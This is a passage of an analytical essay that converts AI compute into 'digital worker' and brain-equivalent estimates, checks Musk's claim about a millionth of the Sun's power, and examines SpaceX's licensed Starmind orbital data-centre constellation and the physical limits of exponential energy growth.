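Epoch AI tried this in October 2025 for OpenAI, whose main model was then GPT-5. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for 10^25 operations a day after allowing for idle time. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

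The harder part is deciding how many tokens make a day's work. Epoch AI used two methods:

- People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives 80 million digital workers.
- On a set of software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. A day's work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

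Epoch AI combined the two and estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

The same chips amount to only about 100,000 people if we divide their operations by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Epoch AI describes the gap as about 500-fold, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. The gap is large either way because GPT-5 needs only 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s to match a person's rate of about eight tokens a second (380 words a minute). That is 200 to 1,200 times less than Carlsmith's middle figure. A language model may do the work of thinking with far less computation than a brain, or eight tokens a second from GPT-5 may be worth much less than a person's thoughts. The results from METR's tasks partly support the second explanation, since GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the thinking-speed method allows.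 Even so, it used well below 10^15 FLOP/s on tasks it could do.

Others have made similar conversions. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that, on tasks models already solve, half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert work, so one chip running day and night would do as much as eight people working 40-hour weeks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, estimates that there were only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods calculates how many digital employees could be paid for with the $90 billion a year that AI providers were earning. It also assumes that a digital employee produces about 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, whereas Epoch AI's produces 240,000, based on human thinking speed.

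To test Altman's and Musk's dates, we can assume that the rest of the world's chips are as productive as OpenAI's. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025 would support 18 times as many workers, or about 130 million. By comparison, roughly 3.6 billion people are employed.

The number of digital workers also grows faster than the number of operations. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that, after accounting for memory and the links between chips, capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as computing power. At that rate, digital workers would outnumber human workers in about March 2028, nine months before Altman's deadline. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give dates from 2025, which would mean it has already happened, to the start of 2030. If the number of digital workers grew only 2.6-fold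 a year, the median date would be mid-2029.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, rely almost entirely on growth rates. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that more efficient models increase the work done per unit of computing power about tenfold a year. Together these multiply AI's cognitive work by 25 each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so they conclude that AI's is growing more than 500 times as fast. They argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years.

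As with Kurzweil's date, the starting point hardly affects the forecast. If today's count of AI workers were a thousand times too high, parity would come only about two years later. Prices also lend some support to the efficiency figure. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5, and everything else for a factor of nearly nine.

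But a fall in the price of a given level of performance produces more workers only if companies use the savings to run more copies at that level. They often run larger models instead, or let models reason for longer, which improves the quality of the work but slows the growth in the number of workers. The calculation also applies only to work that AI can do, because multiplying the number of models by 25 every year doesn't help with a job that no model can do.

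### From millions of workers to one good employee

Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. In October 2025 it noted that people could do many tasks that AI could not do with any amount of computing power. Models have improved a great deal since, but in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six of them on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders of its capabilities index.

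The three ways of comparing machines with people give different answers for the end of 2026. AI has 0.65% of humanity's computing capacity, using Carlsmith's middle figure. Its capacity for work is equivalent to that of about 16% of the world's workers, using Epoch AI's median and assuming growth of 4.6-fold a year. No single AI system can yet fully replace an employee, at least at Epoch AI.

Even with this result, the models may be better than people at some tasks. Altman pointed out in Delhi that AI had gone in little more than a year from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics. A model may be far better than most employees at one part of a job but unable to finish another. An employer needs the whole job done, so the part the model does worst can determine whether it replaces anyone.

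More copies of the same model don't fix a weakness that all of them share. But Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could learn from their work and share what they learned, so they might acquire missing skills much faster than people do. More copies would then lead to new abilities, but only if the models can learn and share in this way.

Machines could outnumber the people who do AI research long before they match humanity as a whole. Seven million digital workers would equal about 0.2% of the world's workforce, but the leading AI companies employ only about 10,000 people. If these digital workers could do AI research, they would outnumber the people who now do it by several hundred to one.

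Counting minds also ignores exceptional ability. Lichtenberg mentions Anthropic's warning that a single cluster of computers could have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel prize winners. That number is 0.6% of humanity. Hardly anyone would put the cluster's share of the world's intellectual capacity that low, but nobody has a rule for calculating the share.

Musk switches, without saying so, between AI's total intelligence and the ability of individual systems. Just after telling The Economist that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence, he said that "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps being human. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a large enough number of merely competent machines could exceed the human total. Altman argues from a superintelligent system to a larger total, which is easier to defend, provided there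 are enough chips to run the copies.

### Forecasters who defined their milestones

Some groups avoid these ambiguities by defining in advance what would count. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" on 10 November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before this update, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

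In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026).

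Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts answer different questions. Replacing AI researchers concerns one occupation, while the institute's milestone covers all of them, so it would be delayed if people kept their lead in even one. The panel also answered half a year earlier, in a year of rapid progress. But the two groups clearly also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th percentile.

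Both groups forecast whether AI can do what a skilled person does, which people can check by giving it the work. They don't forecast the sum of human intelligence or consider how many copies of an AI could run at once. AI could exceed all humans combined before or after it beats every expert. Very large numbers of mediocre systems could do more work than everybody together while the best professionals stayed ahead in a few fields. Or the first system to beat every expert might need so many chips that only a few thousand copies could run, far too few to match the output of billions of people.

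A forecast in either group's terms can be proved wrong in a way that the forecasters would have to accept. Musk's forecast for 2031 and Altman's for 2028 cannot be tested this way, because the result depends on which figure is used for the brain. On present trends, data centres at the end of 2028 would have 4.4 times humanity's capacity by Carlsmith's low figure, but only 4.4% of it by his middle figure.

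## Musk's claim about a millionth of the Sun's power

Musk's claim about the Sun leaves far more room for error than his forecast for 2031. On 16 June 2026 he posted that a millionth of the Sun's power, used for AI, would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". When someone asked whether solar panels in Earth orbit would be enough, Musk replied that factories on the Moon would have to make the panels and radiators, Business Today reported. He gave no date and showed no working, but he named an amount of power, so others can do the calculation.

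### From sunlight to humanities

A millionth of the solar luminosity is 3.8 × 10^20 W. That is about 2,200 times the sunlight that strikes the Earth, 19 million times humanity's energy use and 100 million times the world's electricity generation. Panels at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need an area of 2.8 × 10^11 square kilometres to catch this much light, or about 550 times the Earth's whole surface.

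All living human brains together run on 1.6 × 10^11 W, and a millionth of the Sun's output is 2.4 billion times as much. Musk claimed only "much more than a million", so his claim could hold even if machines were far less efficient than brains. If we call 8.09 billion brain equivalents one humanity, machines could use 47 kW of sunlight per brain equivalent, 2,400 times as much power as a brain uses, and the total would still come to a million humanities.

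Nvidia's B200 chip performs 2.25 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision and 9 × 10^12 at 4-bit. Ordinary silicon panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on them into electricity. With Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, the calculation at 16-bit precision runs as follows:

1. The panels catch 3.8 × 10^20 W of sunlight.
2. They turn 20% of it into electricity, which is 7.6 × 10^19 W.
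3. At 2.25 × 10^12 operations per joule, the chips perform 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP/s.
4. Dividing by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives 1.7 × 10^17 brain equivalents.
5. Dividing by 8.09 billion people gives 21 million humanities.

The table repeats this for both precisions and for Carlsmith's low, middle and high figures. The columns without losses also apply if Musk meant that a millionth of the Sun's output would reach the chips as electricity.

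| Computation assumed for one brain | 16-bit, no losses | 16-bit, 20% conversion | 4-bit, no losses | 4-bit, 20% conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 11 billion | 2.1 billion | 42 billion | 8.5 billion |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 110 million | 21 million | 420 million | 85 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.1 million | 210,000 (too few) | 4.2 million | 850,000 (too few) |

Ten of the twelve combinations exceed a million humanities. The other two assume ordinary solar panels and the highest figure for the brain. The best solar cells made for spacecraft convert about a third of the light into electricity, which would raise the last figure in the table to 1.4 million. With ordinary panels, the claim fails if matching a brain takes more than about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 8 × 10^16 at 4-bit precision.

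### Servers, idle chips and copied brains

The table counts only the power the chips themselves use, and assumes they always run at full speed. Musk himself criticised the first of these shortcuts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, calling it a beginner's mistake to multiply the number of chips by the power each one draws. He estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or 3 kW each. That figure includes networking, storage, enough cooling for the hottest hour of the year and spare capacity for when generators need servicing.

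The electricity from a millionth of the Sun's output would run 2.5 × 10^16 GB300 chips at 3 kW each, about three million for every person alive. An H100 counts as one brain equivalent at Carlsmith's middle figure, and a GB300 is faster. So even with Musk's allowance for a data centre on the ground, the chips at peak speed would have more than three million times the computing power of all human brains combined.

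A complete B200 server draws about 1,800 W per chip, which lowers the worked example's 21 million humanities to 12 million. Idle time lowers the figure more. If the chips ran at 15% of peak speed, it would fall to 1.8 million, and at 5%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, to about 600,000. "Much more than a million" therefore fairly describes what the chips could do at full speed, but with today's hardware and typical use, the margin over a million nearly disappears.

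Better chips could bring the multiple back to a million. The 16-bit figure with 20% conversion, in the bottom row of the table, would reach a million with roughly a fivefold gain in efficiency. Nvidia's chips have recently gained about 30% a year, and at that rate a fivefold gain would take six years. At the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, the same sunlight would power 44 billion humanities at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, or 440 million at 10^17. Nobody will collect a millionth of the Sun's output within six years, so it is reasonable to expect the machines to be more efficient than a B200.

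The claim is much weaker if a "million times humanity" means a million copies of every human mind. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating one brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s as a network of spiking neurons, or 10^25 FLOP/s if the model includes the cell's chemistry. B200s with 16-bit precision would support 21,000 times the human population at the lower estimate, but could run only 17 million people at normal speed at the higher one.

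### Musk's other comparisons

Musk has compared a millionth of the Sun's output with present energy use at least three times in 2026, and the three comparisons disagree.

In his statement on SpaceX's merger with his AI company xAI, Musk wrote that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's power would take "over a million times more energy than our civilization currently uses", as quoted in TechRadar's *Elon Musk says a 'sentient sun' built from a million satellites*. This is correct, though the multiple is closer to 19 million.

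Musk told Patel that a millionth of the Sun's output would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity that civilisation generates, "Give or take an order of magnitude". The ratio is actually 100 million, so his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, well outside his stated margin of a factor of ten.

In March, Musk said on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* that a million times the Earth's electricity use would be roughly a millionth of the Sun's output. It would be about a hundred-millionth. The mistake came from his assumption, recorded in the transcript, *Elon Musk*, that civilisation uses a trillionth of the Sun's energy, since a million trillionths make a millionth. But electricity generation is only a hundredth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, and humanity's total energy use is about a twentieth of a trillionth.

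These errors make a millionth of the Sun's output seem smaller than it is, so correcting them strengthens the claim about intelligence. The power in the *Moonshots* example would be about enough for the million humanities in Musk's later post. If all the electricity the world now generates went to B200s running at 16-bit precision, they would perform about as many operations as humanity does by Carlsmith's middle figure. A million times that electricity would therefore power enough B200s to match about a million humanities. Musk may have reasoned this way, but he hasn't said so.

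The correction makes the project look harder. On *Moonshots*, Musk predicted that the economy would grow tenfold in about ten years. If electricity generation kept growing at that rate, it would reach a million times its present level in 60 years but would take 80 to reach a millionth of the Sun's output. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, which uses total energy demand, gives about 110 years at 15% annual growth and about 780 years at the historical rate. Without growth in the construction rate, the project would take far longer. Musk told Patel that a launcher on the Moon could probably send up a petawatt (10^15 W) of capacity a year. At that rate, installing the 7.6 × 10^19 W in the worked example would take 76,000 years.

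### A "microscopic minority"

On the same podcast, Diamandis asked Musk whether people would soon be a minority, and eventually a "microscopic minority of intelligence on this planet". Musk said yes and extended the idea to the solar system. Phillips, in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence*, attributes "microscopic minority" to Musk "in his words", although the phrase was Diamandis's.

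"Microscopic" is a fair description of humanity's share of intelligence in the solar system if intelligence is measured by counting brain equivalents. If machines had 21 million times as many brain equivalents as humanity, people would make up about the same share of the total as 380 individuals do of the present world population.

Diamandis, though, had asked about this planet and "the very short time", for which the numbers are much less dramatic. All the world's electricity would power only about one humanity on B200s at 16-bit precision, or four at 4-bit, so reducing people's share of the total to 1% would take about 96 times present generation at 16-bit and 24 times at 4-bit. Panels that caught all the sunlight reaching the Earth would power 9,500 humanities at 16-bit precision, but would leave the planet dark. More efficient chips offer a better route. At Ho and colleagues' limit, the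 electricity generated today would power about 2,100 humanities, and people would be 0.05% of the total.

Musk extended the remark to the solar system because, he said, the Earth receives at most about a billionth of the Sun's energy. The true share is a little under half that. He concluded that intelligence in the solar system would be "many orders of magnitude" greater than on Earth. A millionth of the Sun's output is 2,200 times the power available to an Earth that used all its sunlight, and the whole output is about two billion times that power.

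Most of the imbalance between machines and people comes from the sunlight rather than from any advantage of machines over brains. Musk compares machines that have a millionth of the Sun's output with people on one planet. Suppose someone used the same light to grow food, as in the artificial biosphere Dyson first proposed. If crops stored 1% of the light as food, which is generous, and each person needed 100 W, the harvest would feed 3.8 × 10^16 people. That is 4.7 million times the present population, so the machines in the worked example would lead by a factor of only four or five. Machines would still have a large practical advantage, because housing all those people in space would take far more material than a fleet of computers, and populations grow slowly.

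In the December interview that Huxiu translated, Musk said even a population of several trillion could not compete with the machines' computing power. The worked example assumes present chips and a millionth of the Sun's output, and gives about 34,000 brain equivalents for each of five trillion people, so he is right under those assumptions.

He also raised the multiple in that interview, making a much bolder claim than in June. He said that capturing even a small part of the Sun's energy and converting it efficiently into computation would yield a quadrillion (10^15) times all human brains combined. By Carlsmith's middle figure, B200s running at 4-bit precision on ordinary solar panels would need the output of about twelve Suns to reach that. The best conventional chips that Ho and colleagues think possible would need about 2% of one Sun's output. The claim can be defended if "efficiently"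 means close to the limits of the technology and 2% counts as a small part, but 2% is 20,000 times the power Musk had in mind in June.

### Where the arithmetic stops

Musk's June post holds under most assumptions about the brain and the hardware if it is read as a claim about brain equivalents. But Musk wrote "intelligence", which also requires assuming that intelligence grows in proportion to computation and that machine and biological intelligence can be measured on a common scale. Changing the numbers in the table can't test either assumption.

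On *Moonshots*, Musk described progress in AI as a series of S-curves, in which a breakthrough brings rapid gains until "you hit logarithmic returns until there's another breakthrough". He was talking about progress over time, but the same pattern could apply to computation, in which case ability would not grow in proportion to it. If each doubling of computation added a fixed amount of ability, a millionfold increase would add only about twenty times that amount. Musk nevertheless concluded from the amount of energy alone that the resulting intelligence would "solve everything you can possibly think of".

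The scale used to measure intelligence is also a problem. In the same conversation, Musk suggested that prediction is "arguably the best metric for intelligence". If we score predictions by how often they come true, the highest possible score is 100%, so a machine could be at most about 1.7 times as accurate as a person who is right 60% of the time.

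## SpaceX's plan for a million data-centre satellites

Musk proposes to collect the Sun's energy with satellites that carry their own computers, and SpaceX now has permission to launch the first million. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, on 30 January 2026 and merged with xAI a few days later. In his statement on the merger, Musk said SpaceX would first launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, which would add 100 gigawatts (GW) a year. He said launches from Earth could eventually add a terawatt (TW, or 1,000 GW) a year. Factories on the Moon would then build satellites from lunar material and launch them into deep space electromagnetically, adding 500 to 1,000 TW a year.

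The lunar stage would need an enormous industry. At 100 kW per tonne, 1,000 TW of computing would weigh ten billion tonnes, about five times the world's annual steel production.

SpaceX applied to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the agency's launch deadlines and the bond that a company forfeits if it misses them. These rules discourage companies from reserving frequencies they never use.

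### The licence of November 2026

The FCC licensed the constellation, which SpaceX now calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026. The licence allows up to a million satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. The FCC did not grant the exemption from deadlines that SpaceX had requested. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040.

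These deadlines start very easy and become very hard. SpaceX has seven years to get one satellite working, then two more to add another 99,999. In the last two years of the schedule, it would have to add nearly 700 a day. SpaceX risks little money by trying, because the FCC's new rules require no bond from a system of this kind (Canales, *Starmind*, 2026).

The FCC left open what will happen to most of the satellites when they stop working. It normally requires a dead satellite to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km, but SpaceX must file a final plan before it uses the other four, which start at 686 km or higher. Air resistance is so weak at those heights that an ordinary dead satellite can stay up for centuries. Canales notes that nearly all the satellites in SpaceX's layout would fly above 600 km. SpaceX asked to move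 some of its old satellites into other orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC deferred that request.

Amazon's satellite company Kuiper, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse the licence. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space policy, asked for approval in phases tied to demonstrations. The FCC rejected the petitions and held that the licence served the public interest. It said the project's commercial prospects were not its concern. It also said it had no authority over environmental objections, so it carried out no environmental review. NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who called the plan "a fantasy" and warned that one collision could set off a cascade of others. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work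 at Viasat, but his main evidence comes from SpaceX's own filings and public launch approvals.

Astronomers still oppose the plan. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky*, that the astronomical society considers the satellites a fundamental threat to ground-based telescopes. The society expects them to be larger and brighter than existing satellites and to stay visible for longer. It also worries that heat from their computers will interfere with infrared telescopes.

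### One satellite

SpaceX published its first design, AI1, in June 2026. The satellite is 70 metres across with its panels open, and its computers draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. TechSpot (2026) reports that Musk compared it to one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws 140 kW. Prototypes should fly in early 2027, according to Notebookcheck. The project's web page, SpaceX's *Starmind*, gives late 2027 as the earliest date for mass production at a factory in Bastrop, Texas.

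The satellites in the full constellation would be larger. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) gives each one 175 kW of computing on average and 250 kW at peak. On 1 December, Nvidia announced a computer for them, the Kyber Galaxy, which fits 72 of its new Rubin chips into a third of the space of the ground version. Heffernan estimates that one Kyber Galaxy would use roughly the whole 175 kW.

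Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 W per square metre. AI1's panels produce 250 W per square metre, according to Quartz (2026), so they convert about 18% of the sunlight to electricity. Generating 175 kW therefore takes 700 square metres of panels. SpaceX plans to use orbits that follow the line between day and night, where a satellite is almost always in sunlight. Its application also covered orbits tilted 30° to the equator, where a satellite would spend roughly a third of its time in the Earth's shadow and need large batteries to keep computing.

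All the electricity that the computers use turns into heat, and in a vacuum a satellite can only get rid of heat by radiating it. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces, the Stefan–Boltzmann law of thermal radiation gives the area needed:

**area = P ÷ (2 × ε × σ × T⁴)**

P is the heat in watts, T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and is about 0.9 for a good coating. If the coolant keeps the panel at 60 °C, or 333 K, each face radiates about 630 W per square metre, so getting rid of 175 kW takes a panel of about 140 square metres. Heat from the Earth adds perhaps a tenth to that area. At 20 °C the panel would need to be 230 square metres, and at 100 °C only 90.

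The radiator needs about a fifth of the area of the solar panels. A satellite of this size can lose heat fast enough, though Becker is right that physics limits the rate. The harder problem is building a light radiator that works for years without maintenance, since a single leak could disable the satellite. AI1 therefore has spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids.

Radiation from space can also damage chips or corrupt their data. The best public test comes from Google, which has its own plan for orbital computing, Project Suncatcher. In a study published in November 2025, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues fired a proton beam at one of Google's AI chips. They expected a shielded chip at an altitude of 650 km to receive about 750 rad in five years. The tested chip's memory started to behave irregularly at about 2,000 rad, but the chip had not failed permanently at 15,000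 rad. They thought the error rate would probably be acceptable for running models but wanted more research on training. Most of Starmind's satellites would fly higher than 650 km, where the dose is larger.

Chips also fail for ordinary reasons, and nobody will be able to swap a broken one in orbit. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, the number of interruptions in a year would equal about 9% of the number of chips, though not every interruption meant a dead chip. Musk told Patel that most failures happen early, so SpaceX can find the bad chips by running them on the ground before launch.

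AI1 provides about 70 kW of peak computing per tonne, so it weighs a little over two tonnes. The larger satellite would weigh about three tonnes, so a million of them would weigh about three million tonnes. Launching them all would take about 30,000 flights if SpaceX's Starship rocket carried 100 tonnes each time. Starship had reached orbit twice by the beginning of December. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and at that rate launching all the satellites would take about 200 years.

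SpaceX would also have to keep replacing the satellites. If each lasted five years, about the life of the company's Starlink internet satellites, SpaceX would need 200,000 replacements a year, which would take 6,000 launches, or 16 a day. If the old satellites burned up in the atmosphere, they would add about 1,600 tonnes of material to it each day. Most estimates put the amount from natural meteoroids at tens of tonnes a day.

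### Is orbit cheaper than the ground?

In February 2026 Musk told Patel that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months. He argued that a solar panel in orbit collects about five times as much energy as one on the ground and needs no batteries for the night. An orbital data centre also needs no land or grid connection.

When asked about the idea in New Delhi the same month, Sam Altman called it "ridiculous" under present conditions. He compared the cost of launches with the cost of power on Earth, and wondered how anyone would fix a broken chip in space. He thought orbital data centres might make sense one day but would not matter at scale this decade. Altman competes with Musk and buys his computing on the ground, so both men have a commercial interest in the positions they take.

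The Google study quantifies the first of Altman's objections by calculating a satellite's launch cost per kilowatt of power it supplies, spread over its life. At about $3,600 per kilogram, the study's figure for recent launch prices, launching a satellite like the smaller Starlinks would cost $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $810. Power for data centres on the ground costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. Google's researchers think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, several years after Musk's date.

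AI1's published figures give nearly the same answer. Each kilowatt of average computing requires about 18 kilograms in orbit. At $200 per kilogram, launching that mass costs $3,600, or about $710 a year over five years. A kilowatt of electricity on the ground costs about $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for American industry. So even at Google's price, the launch alone would cost about as much as the electricity it replaces, and SpaceX would still have to pay for the satellite.

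But electricity is only a small part of the cost of AI. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, most of it for computing equipment. That is at least $50,000 per kilowatt, or $10,000 a year if the equipment lasts five years. Even free electricity would cut the total cost by only about 7%. If 3% of a satellite's chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, it would do about 7% less computing over five years, which would cancel the saving. In four independent cost models reviewed by Canales, computing in orbit costs from about one and a half times to more than three times as much as on the ground.

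Musk's argument about speed is stronger than his argument about price. If a company can't get electricity for its chips, each idle year wastes a fifth of their useful life, or about $10,000 per kilowatt. If computing in orbit cost one and a half times as much as on the ground, it would add roughly $27,000 per kilowatt over five years. A company would therefore save money by using orbit only if it would otherwise wait nearly three years for power. Some sites may have to wait that long, but there would be a reason to launch a million satellites only if most of the industry did.

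### From 175 gigawatts to a millionth of the Sun

The full constellation would have 175 GW of computing, about two to three times the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025, depending on the estimate. Heffernan calculates that it would hold about 70 million Rubin chips and perform 3.5 × 10^24 operations a second at 4-bit precision. With Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is 3.5 billion brain equivalents, or 43% of the human population. Carlsmith's low figure gives 43 times the human population, and his high figure gives 0.4% of it.

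If SpaceX finishes Starmind, one company's satellites could have computing capacity comparable to that of the whole human population. Starmind's 700 square kilometres of solar panels would be about 7,000 times Wright's estimate of the total area of panels now in orbit, but they would catch only about 2.5 × 10^-15 of the Sun's light. On Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, where humanity is at 0.73 and a Type II civilisation is at 2, Starmind would raise humanity's rating by 0.0004.

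A millionth of the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10^20 W, is about two billion times the power Starmind would use for computing. Starmind's panels convert less than a fifth of the sunlight that falls on them, so it is fairer to use that sunlight for the comparison, which gives a ratio of 400 million. Either way, the satellites needed to collect that much power could not fit around the Earth, and nearly all would have to orbit the Sun.

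At 1,000 TW a year, the highest rate Musk mentioned, the lunar factories would need 380,000 years to install 3.8 × 10^20 W of computing, a millionth of the Sun's output. The earlier example gave 76,000 years only because it assumed that a fifth of the sunlight would become electricity. Both figures assume that satellites last for ever. If they last five years, SpaceX would never have more than 5,000 TW running at once at that rate. To reach that total, it would have to keep increasing the rate of construction, as happens when each year's production helps to pay for or build a larger production the next year.

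### How long exponential growth takes

The formula that Nachtrieb and Smith use for the Sun's whole output works for any target. Power use that starts at P₀ and grows continuously at a rate r is P₀ × e^(rt) after t years. Setting this equal to a target P₁ and taking logarithms gives

**t = ln(P₁ ÷ P₀) ÷ r**

A millionth of the Sun's output is 19 million times humanity's energy use. The natural logarithm of 19 million is 16.8, so reaching that level at 15% growth a year would take 112 years. The table gives the results for other growth rates and for a start from Starmind's 175 GW.

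| Growth rate | A millionth of the Sun, from humanity's energy use | A millionth of the Sun, from Starmind | The whole Sun, from humanity's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1,680 years | 2,150 years | 3,060 years |
| 2.14% a year | 780 years | 1,000 years | 1,430 years |
| 15% a year | 112 years | 143 years | 204 years |
| Doubling every year | 24 years | 31 years | 44 years |

Kardashev estimated that energy use growing at 1% a year would reach the Sun's entire output in 3,200 years. That is a little longer than the figure here because he started from the lower energy use of 1964. At a constant growth rate, a millionfold increase takes the same time whether it is from one watt to a million watts or from a millionth of the Sun's output to all of it. At 15% a year, it takes 92 years.

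To meet the last deadline in Starmind's licence, SpaceX would have to double the constellation between 2038 and 2040, which is faster than 15% growth a year. If the constellation kept doubling every two years, its computing would draw a millionth of the Sun's output about 62 years later, in the early 2100s. Musk's stages go from 100 GW a year to 1,000 TW a year, a ten-thousandfold increase in production. That would take 13 years if production doubled every year, or 61 years if it grew at 15% a year.

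Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% growth rate from data centres' electricity use over the past five years, but apply it to all human energy use. Data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is itself only part of energy use. From that starting point, data centres alone would have to sustain 15% growth for about 150 years to reach a millionth of the Sun's output, rather than 112, a modest delay.

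This growth must eventually stop. Once a civilisation was using all of the Sun's light, it would need other stars to keep growing, and it would have to reach them at an ever-increasing speed. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth at 15% would require it to expand faster than light after about 237 years, 33 years after it began using all of the Sun's light.

### Waste heat on Earth

If all the growth took place on Earth, heat would stop it much sooner. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that strikes it and radiates the same amount of energy into space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the planet to 373 K, the boiling point of water. At that temperature the Earth would radiate about 4.6 times as much as it does now. The extra heat, 3.6 times what it radiates now, is about 22,000 times humanity's present energy use. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10,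 so energy use growing at 15% a year would reach that level in 67 years.

They measure the rise in temperature from about 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates into space. The average surface temperature is 288 K because the atmosphere traps heat, and starting from there brings forward the date when the oceans would boil by about five years. People would be in trouble long before then. By the same method, waste heat would warm the surface by three degrees after about 37 years, even without the extra water vapour that a warmer atmosphere would hold. If data centres alone grew at 15%, the oceans would reach boiling point after about 107 years.

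Fusion would not help, because it produces heat like any other fuel. The oceans hold enough deuterium for fusion to last 147 years at 15% growth, but the heat would become unbearable while most of that fuel was still left. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they can't supply more energy than the Earth receives from the sun.

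The best long-term argument for SpaceX's plan is that a satellite computing in orbit radiates nearly all of its heat into space. The argument also suits Blue Origin, Smith's employer, which has its own application for orbital data centres before the FCC. But it concerns the distant future, because if SpaceX built Starmind's 175 GW of computers on the ground, they would add less than 1% to the heat that people already produce, and the Earth could easily radiate that away.

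### Why growth may slow

Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth of AI before it reaches any physical limit. If demand exceeds supply, electricity will become more expensive and AI services less profitable. Chips and software will become more efficient, so each task will need less energy. Companies may put less of their computing into training, which uses a great deal of energy, and more into running finished models. Developers may also run out of good text to train on, perhaps by 2032.

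Rising prices are the most reliable of these limits, because they restrain demand more the faster it grows. Efficiency reduces the energy per task, but it also makes tasks cheaper, which may lead people to use AI so much more that total energy use rises. Running models may not save much energy either, now that reasoning models do a lot of computing before they answer.

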